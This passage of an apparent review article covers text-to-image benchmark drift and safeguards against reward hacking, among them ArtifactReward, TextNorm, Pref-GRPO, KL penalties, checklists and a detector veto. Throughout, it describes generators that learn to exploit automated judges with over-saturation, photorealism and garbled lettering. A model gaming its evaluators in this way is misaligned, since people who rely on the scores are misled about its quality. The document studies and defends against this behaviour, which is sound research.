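Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to the detector and CLIP, which are no longer reliable on images from newer generators. The fixed rules also cause mistakes, so a correct image of a "suitcase under a table" may fail because the two boxes overlap too much. The benchmark has also become too easy. People gave FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at least 94.8% each when a language model expanded the prompts beforehand, which leaves little room to measure progress.

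This complicates any comparison between fine-tuned generators and others. After Flow-GRPO training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 95% on GenEval, about 20 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. But people gave Gemini 93% on those prompts, so most of the gap comes from the detector rejecting images that people accept. A generator trained on the detector's scores has learned to avoid images the detector rejects, even those a person would accept.

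Replacing the detector with a VLM doesn't prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore, which uses a VLM to judge whether an image shows the whole prompt, with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model separated correct from incorrect images well for generators older than itself and less well for newer ones.

Their own method, Soft-TIFA, asks about each object, attribute and relation separately and combines the probabilities of the right answers. With a geometric mean, the score is

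$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\right)^{1/N}$$

where $P(a_i)$ is the VLM's probability for the correct answer to question $i$. One very low probability pulls this score down more than it would an ordinary average. Soft-TIFA declined less on newer generators, perhaps because simple questions depend less on the style of the image. Kamath and colleagues warn that it may still drift over a longer period.

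### Does a high arena rank mean better prompt faithfulness?

Arena votes avoid the errors of an automated judge, but an overall vote doesn't measure prompt faithfulness separately. For *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) selected 310 difficult prompts from the Arena leaderboard's users. The prompts average about 430 words. Gemini 3 Pro turned each one into roughly 30 yes/no questions, which Gemini 3 Flash answers from the image. If an object is missing, all questions about its colour or position count as failed.

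| Generator | Checklist score | Arena score | Place among these 11 by arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 85.5% | 1244 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 84.9% | 1170 | 3 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 79.6% | 1242 | 2 |
| Recraft V4 | 78.7% | 1109 | 10 |
| Wan 2.6 | 76.8% | 1132 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 76.8% | 1152 | 4 |
| GPT Image 1 | 72.2% | 1115 | 9 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 68.0% | 1148 | 6 |
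| Imagen 4 | 65.9% | 1130 | 8 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 60.9% | 1151 | 5 |
| Ideogram 3 | 52.3% | 1049 | 11 |

Across the full table, the rank correlation between arena score and faithfulness is about 0.65, so Ban, Xie and colleagues' conclusion that a high arena rank fails to predict faithfulness is too strong. The same three generators lead on both measures, and the same one comes last. Among the other seven, the correlation is about −0.4, which with so few generators is compatible with no relationship. HunyuanImage 3.0 beats Recraft V4 by 42 arena points but trails it by 18 points on the checklist.

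Ban, Xie and colleagues' explanation is that voters sometimes put beauty ahead of details. The prompts could also matter, because arena scores reflect all kinds of requests, while the benchmark contains only unusually long and complicated ones. Counting only the arena votes on similarly long and complicated prompts would separate the two explanations.

Gemini models write and answer the checklist's questions, and a Gemini generator ranks first, so the checklist may favour Google's images. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead, no generator moved by more than one place, so the choice of question writer matters little. But Gemini 3 Flash still answered them, so this test can't detect leniency towards Google's images. Its answers matched a human annotator's in 93.0% of cases on images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. GenEval's drift is a reason to repeat that check on images from the generators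 in the table.

### Choosing a judge and checking its verdicts

An evaluation needs a judge that differs from the training reward and, if the comparison involves best-of-N, from the picker too. A different name or developer isn't enough. OWLv2 had no part in Flow-GRPO's training, but the detector judge built on it favoured the trained generator because it checked colours the same way as the reward. Idefics3 was unrelated to the picker but still accepted many of the picker's mistakes.

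Adding a second judge of the same kind therefore gives limited protection. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which presents a method for improving generators, reports separate scores from Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B. Comparing the scores can reveal a quirk of one model, but both are VLMs answering questions about the prompt, so they may overlook the same faults. The paper's four yes/no questions about unrequested visual styles are a more useful addition, because a check against the prompt alone would miss those styles.

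Averaging different kinds of judges can't replace human labels when the judges disagree. In Bhatnagar's original comparison, the average lead across the detector and VLM judges was 5.2 points, close to the 5.5 points from human labels. In the repeat, the judges' average was 3.4 points, about half the 6.5 points from human labels.

The human labels have to cover the images that each system actually delivers. A developer can label a random sample from each system, measure the judge's error rates on it, and correct the share of images that the judge passed:

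$$p = \frac{\text{share passed} - f}{s - f}$$

Bhatnagar's VLM judge passed 77.1% of the picks. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on picks gives $(0.771-0.347)/(0.950-0.347)$, or 70.3%, which matches people's verdict apart from rounding. Correcting it with the judge's error rates on the trained generator's images gives 76.5%, which wrongly keeps the picks ahead. A judge's error rates on ordinary images therefore can't be relied on to correct its verdicts on selected ones.

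The sample also has to be large enough. Bhatnagar's original plan included human labels for only 80 prompts. The trained generator was 1.3 points ahead on those, with a 95% interval from 6.3 points behind to 8.8 ahead. Even with all 398 prompts, the two systems got different verdicts on 96, and the trained generator won 59 of them.

People should also answer questions about specific, visible facts where possible, because an overall vote would bring back shared biases such as a preference for attractive faces.

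## Which safeguards limit the damage, and how well do they work?

Developers have tried to limit reward hacking by improving the judge, changing how its score is used in training, limiting how much training changes the generator, and combining several rewards. Most of the evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from other automated judges, which may miss the same faults as the judge used in training.

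| Safeguard | What it does | Who assessed the results below |
|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | Adds a judge for malformed objects | GPT-4o and two fine-tuned VLMs |
| TextNorm | Compares an image's score with its scores for altered prompts | People |
| Pref-GRPO | Trains on win rates in place of scores | Automated judges |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | Discounts scores that a tiny change to the image would lower | Automated judges, plus 17 people |
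| KL penalty and early stopping | Limit how far the generator moves | Automated judges |
| RubricRL | Scores each image on a checklist written for its prompt | An object detector |
| Combined recipe for FLUX.2-dev | Mixes preferences, checklists and exploit detectors | Automated judges, then voters on Arena |

### A judge for malformed objects

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward because none of the rewards they tested stopped their generator from drawing bent rackets and extra limbs. It consists of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a written instruction. The VLM's weights stay fixed, and an automatic procedure improves the instruction using about 200 images labelled as clean or flawed:

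1. The VLM applies the current instruction to the labelled images.
2. A language model examines some of the wrong answers and works out what the instruction lacks.
3. It writes new versions, and the ones that best separate clean from flawed images go into the next round.

The first instruction was a single question about unrealistic artefacts. An optimised version lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes a direction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The score is the vision-language model's probability of answering that the image has no artefacts.

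On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images, ArtifactReward was right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the next best judge. Hong and colleagues don't say that they kept these pairs separate from the images used for tuning, so 80% may overstate its accuracy.

They then added ArtifactReward to each of their earlier training runs. GPT-4o gave these ratings to images from the 7-billion-parameter generator, which scored 0.55 for both qualities before training:

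| Main reward | Realism, alone | Realism, with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics, alone | Aesthetics, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Realism rose in every case, usually with some loss in aesthetics. The largest gain came with HPSv2, which had lowered realism when used alone. GPT-4o is poor at spotting impossible anatomy, so part of the gain may come from more natural colours, which Hong and colleagues also observed, rather than from better-formed bodies. ArtifactReward still scores the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training could favour the kinds of fault it misses.

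### Scoring the same image against altered prompts

TextNorm, from Kim and colleagues' 2024 work on confidence-aware rewards, tests whether a high score really depends on the prompt. The judge scores an image against the original prompt and against versions with a changed detail, such as a different number of objects. TextNorm then converts the scores into shares:

$$\tilde r(x,c) = \frac{e^{r(x,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(x,c')/\tau}}$$

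The sum covers the original prompt $c$ and the altered ones, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences count. Suppose the prompt asks for four deer. With $\tau = 1$, two made-up images might score as follows:

| Image | Score for "four deer" | Score for "three deer" | Score for "five deer" | TextNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful, three deer | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.33 |
| Plain, four deer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

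The beautiful image has the higher raw score, but its score stays about the same whatever number of deer the prompt specifies, so TextNorm ranks the plain image higher.

Any bonus that doesn't depend on the prompt cancels out of TextNorm's formula. This removes the undeserved bonus for blurred backgrounds, but it also removes credit for good drawing, which may help explain why people found the images from Kim and colleagues' adjusted reward more faithful but lower in quality. TextNorm also can't supply information that the judge lacks. If a judge can't tell left from right, swapping the two words in the prompt barely changes its score.

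### Win rates in place of scores

Pref-GRPO changes what the generator trains on. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues generate $G$ images, have UnifiedReward-Think compare them in pairs, and use each image's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of images that image } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}$$

GRPO then normalises the win rates as it would scores. Using win rates limits how much a single image can influence an update. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ when raw scores are used. With win rates, if the judge's pairwise choices give a consistent ranking, the rates are evenly spaced and the best image has an advantage of 1.53, however large its lead in score. Win rates don't help with near ties, which still turn into a full ranking.

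Wang and colleagues tested this on FLUX.1-dev. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check specific points in images generated from 600 prompts.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
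| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think's comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

The fourth row helps separate the effects of Pref-GRPO's two changes. Converting the same judge's scores into win rates raised the UniGenBench score by 0.7 points, and replacing that judge with one that compares images directly added another 5.1. Most of the measured gain therefore came from replacing the judge.

Converting scores to win rates may matter more for stability. Training directly on UnifiedReward's scores darkens the images, but sample images show much less darkening when training uses win rates calculated from those scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. The samples support that, but the benchmark scores don't measure stability well. For example, the HPSv2-trained generator scored higher on PickScore than the original, even though its images became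 over-saturated.

Gemini, the judge for UniGenBench, agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 points. That makes the benchmark's results more credible, but it doesn't measure whether people prefer the trained generator's images.

Wang and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts during Pref-GRPO training, which lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.5 to 67.9. Pref-GRPO is therefore robust to moderate random noise, but the experiment didn't test consistently biased verdicts.

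Pairwise comparison increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16 images. The published number of judge calls implies that the judge compared each pair only once, so position bias could affect the win rates.

### Discounting fragile scores

Kim and Sim address training that passes gradients through the judge, where a tiny change to an image can produce a large rise in score. They replace each score with the lowest score in the image's immediate neighbourhood:

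$$\tilde r(x,c) = \min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta,c)$$

An image then gets a high reward only if very similar images also score well. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so they approximate it:

1. The generator draws an image, and the judge's gradient gives the direction in which the score falls fastest.
2. The method moves the image a short distance $\rho$ in that direction.
3. It calculates the training update from the judge's score for the moved image.

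Before calculating the update, the method also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the score. The judge does not need to be retrained.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 in this way and assessed the images with two other scorers. Before training, the model's images scored 20.55 on PickScore and −0.07 on ImageReward.

| Training method | PickScore, ordinary | PickScore, sharpness-aware | ImageReward, ordinary | ImageReward, sharpness-aware |
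|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 20.67 | 20.91 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 20.21 | 21.53 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| ReFL | 21.96 | 22.13 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The table omits a fourth method, DRTune, because Kim and Sim report two different ImageReward figures for it after sharpness-aware training (1.452 and 0.903).

The new method improved AlignProp most, raising its PickScore by 1.32 points after ordinary training had pushed it below the base model's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a 79% chance of winning. ReFL's gain of 0.17 corresponds to 54%. With the newer Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL gained only 0.04, which corresponds to 51%, and the generator ended up about level with its base model.

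Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they describe the study as too small for definitive conclusions. Most of the evidence therefore comes from PickScore and ImageReward, which reward some of the same image qualities as HPSv2.

The method should work best against narrow errors, where a slight change to the pixels eliminates the high score. It should do little against a bonus for attractive faces, because a slightly altered attractive face is still attractive, and the lowest score nearby still includes nearly all of the bonus. Kim and Sim have tested the method only with gradient-based training and leave policy gradients and DPO for future work.

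### Holding the generator back

A KL penalty limits real improvements as well as reward-model errors. Suppose the reward model correctly gives one kind of image an extra 0.5 points and mistakenly gives another an extra 1 point. With a penalty weight of 0.2, ideal training multiplies their relative probabilities by about 12 and 148. Doubling the penalty weight reduces these factors to about 3.5 and 12. This reduces the error's effect more than the improvement's, but training still boosts the wrongly rewarded images more than the better ones.

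Penalties have had mixed results in practice. A well-chosen penalty preserved image quality in Flow-GRPO's experiments, but the penalty in the DiT-Reward and HPSv3 runs didn't prevent reward hacking.

Early stopping needs people, or at least a judge other than the reward model, to find the best checkpoint, and even that checkpoint may be no better than the base model. Ban and colleagues trained on their Arena reward model alone, with a small KL penalty, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash assess five checkpoints between steps 30 and 150. The best FLUX.2-dev checkpoint won 50.7% of comparisons with the base model, indistinguishable from a tie. The best Ideogram 4 checkpoint won only 26.6%, although that run also had a separate reward for correct lettering. The test would have missed any brief improvement before step 30.

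### Adding a second judge

Averaging two judges' scores helps if only one of them overrates a flaw. In the earlier example, a flaw spread from 1% of images to 60% because one judge overrated it by 1 point. If a second judge treats flawed and clean images equally, averaging halves the bonus, and the share rises to only 11%. If both judges overrate the flaw by 1 point, the share still reaches 60%.

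Experiments with real judges show a similar partial benefit. Adding Grounding DINO to HPSv2 didn't eliminate the over-saturation that Hong and colleagues saw. When Wang and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2, the UniGenBench score rose from 58.8 to 61.8, slightly above the untrained generator's, but sample images still showed some reward hacking.

### Rewards from checklists

A rubric can add specific requirements that a preference score may neglect. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a commercial VLM, o4-mini, to write and apply a checklist for each prompt. The VLM generates criteria several times, with the topics reordered to make the list more varied, and then chooses the ten most important. These can cover objects, counts, positions and lettering as well as realism and aesthetics. The reward is the share of criteria that the image fully meets.

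They tested it on two generators that build images piece by piece, named here after the language models inside them. These are the GenEval scores:

| Reward | Phi3, 3.8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.4% |
| CLIPScore | 80.9% | 56.7% |
| HPSv2 | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 80.0% | 57.3% |
| RubricRL | 84.7% | 60.1% |

RubricRL scored highest with both generators. On counting, the larger generator improved from 46% to 61%, while the smaller one stayed at about 25%. Perhaps the smaller generator drew the right number of objects too rarely for training to reinforce it.

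GenEval's detector measures whether the objects are correct, so these scores are weak evidence of how the images look. A model can exploit a checklist too. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev only on a checklist of what the prompt requested, the trained model won just 36.6% of comparisons with the base model. Its images had lost detail and sometimes the requested style. RubricRL's broader criteria may reduce this problem, but only if o4-mini detects these losses.

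AutoRubric-T2I's learned rules also go beyond what the prompt states, but they can inherit the voters' priorities.

### A recipe that combines them

Ban and colleagues combine preference and checklist rewards so that each covers some of what the other misses. Their recipe has four parts:

- A *preference reward* comes from the Arena reward model or PickScore.
- A *faithfulness checklist* asks whether the image contains what the prompt requested. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 182,000 questions for the 10,000 training prompts.
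- A *constraint checklist* asks whether the image leaves out what the user didn't want. It applies only to strict prompts.
- Two *exploit detectors* look for faults that appeared in an earlier training run.

Another VLM, Qwen3.6-27B, answers all the checklist and detector questions during training.

The constraint checklist is meant to limit the clutter that a faithfulness reward can encourage. For example, one prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness rewards drew the steam but also put a solid toy horse on the table, presumably because that made "toy" easier to recognise.

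Whether an addition is a mistake depends on the prompt. "Cat in red moccasins" leaves the background open, whereas a request for a spaceship "with no background" rules one out. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 3,140 of the training prompts as strict, 4,443 as neutral and 2,405 as open. On a sample of 400 evaluation prompts, two of the researchers agreed 89.5% of the time with its decision on whether a prompt was strict.

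Ban and colleagues first normalise the preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards over the batch. Write the results as $z_{\text{pref}}$, $z_{\text{faith}}$ and $z_{\text{constr}}$. The total is

$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}$$

where $g$ is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\bar z_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference reward after a possible veto.

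### How the veto works

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best generator without detectors and found two recurring exploits, garbled lettering and unwanted photorealism. The VLM detects unwanted photorealism by comparing the new image with the base model's image for the same prompt, in both orders. A detected fault counts only if it conflicts with the prompt, so photorealism is acceptable when someone asks for a photograph.

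If a relevant detector finds a fault, $v$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The veto is

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},0)$$

It cancels a positive preference reward and leaves a negative one unchanged. Here is a made-up case with four images for a strict prompt that asks for a storybook illustration:

| Image | Preference | Faithfulness | Constraints | Fault found | Total without veto | Total with veto |
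|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, photorealistic | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Yes | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Attractive, storybook style | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | No | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Plain, storybook style | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dull, photorealistic | −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | Yes | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Without the veto, the striking photorealistic image has the highest total. With it, the attractive storybook image does.

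DiffusionNFT then turns each total into a training weight, with 0.5 as the neutral value. In this recipe, if the totals in the batch have a standard deviation of 1, the weight is

$$w = 0.5 + 0.1\,(R-\bar R)$$

for differences of up to 5 points from the group average $\bar R$. The veto lowers the striking image's weight from 0.65 to 0.50, so the generator no longer learns to imitate it but isn't pushed away from it either. The attractive storybook image rises from 0.60 to 0.65. The dull photorealistic image also rises, from 0.25 to 0.30, because the veto lowers the group average. The generator still moves away from it, but a little less strongly.

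A simpler design would add a reward for passing the detectors. Suppose 90% of images pass and the developer normalises this reward like the others. Passing then adds 0.33 and failing subtracts 3, so a rare detector error can outweigh a large difference in quality. This design also rewards images that merely avoid the fault, for example by leaving out lettering altogether.

### Which parts helped?

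Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with different combinations and had two vision-language models compare the results with the base model. The preference reward in these runs was the Arena model.

| Rewards | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
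| Both, with constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| The same, with detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Combining the preference and faithfulness rewards clearly helps, since it beats either reward alone with both VLMs as judges. The benefit of restricting constraints to strict prompts is less certain, because there is almost no difference when GPT-5.4 is the judge.

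Judged by Gemini, the veto had a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% for the added reward and 64.2% for training without any detectors. The veto therefore avoided the harm done by the added reward but did not improve the overall win rate.

The veto may still have reduced the two exploits. Clean lettering was the reason for 9% of wins by the generator trained with the veto, compared with 3% for the one trained without detectors. This evidence is indirect, and counting garbled images before and after would measure the effect better.

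The two generators also often failed on different prompts. The one without detectors clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the one with the veto on 234, but only 92 prompts were common to both sets. Ban and colleagues therefore averaged the weight changes that the two training runs had made to FLUX.2-dev. With Gemini as the judge, the averaged generator won 66.0% of comparisons, which was higher than either original generator's win rate but within the margin of error. When the preference reward came from PickScore, averaging raised the win rate more, from 58.1% and 57.1% to 62.6%.

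### The test with human voters

Arena's blind votes gave these results:

| Generator | Arena score |
|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, base model | 1,133 |
| FLUX.2-dev, trained without detectors | 1,190 |
| FLUX.2-dev, average of the runs with and without detectors | 1,202 |
| Ideogram 4, base model | 1,204 |
| Ideogram 4, trained without detectors | 1,224 |

FLUX.2-dev's 69-point gain is far larger than the margin of error and means that it wins about 60% of votes against its base model. Most of the gain came before Ban and colleagues added detectors. The last 12 points correspond to winning 52% of votes and could easily be due to chance. Ideogram 4 gained less, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

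This is the best human evidence for any safeguard discussed here, but it covers the recipe as a whole. Voters didn't compare the veto with the added reward, or constraints on all prompts with constraints on strict ones. They also didn't assess the preference-only generator, so the evidence that the checklists improved on it comes only from VLM judgments.

All six authors list Arena as an affiliation, and the company supplied the training prompts, the final test and the votes for the reward model. The gain may therefore partly reflect tastes specific to Arena's users. Ban and colleagues also tried 791 prompts from MMRB2. On these, the averaged generator won 60.1% of comparisons with the base model, and the preference-only generator won 52.7%. This makes it less likely that the gain depends on Arena's prompts, but an automated judge decided those comparisons.

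The detectors cover only the two exploits that the researchers had already found. The researchers wrote none for Ideogram 4 because its trained version showed no clear exploits. If either generator learned a new exploit during longer training, such as giving every face the same expression, the veto would not remove the preference reward for those images until someone noticed the pattern and wrote another detector.
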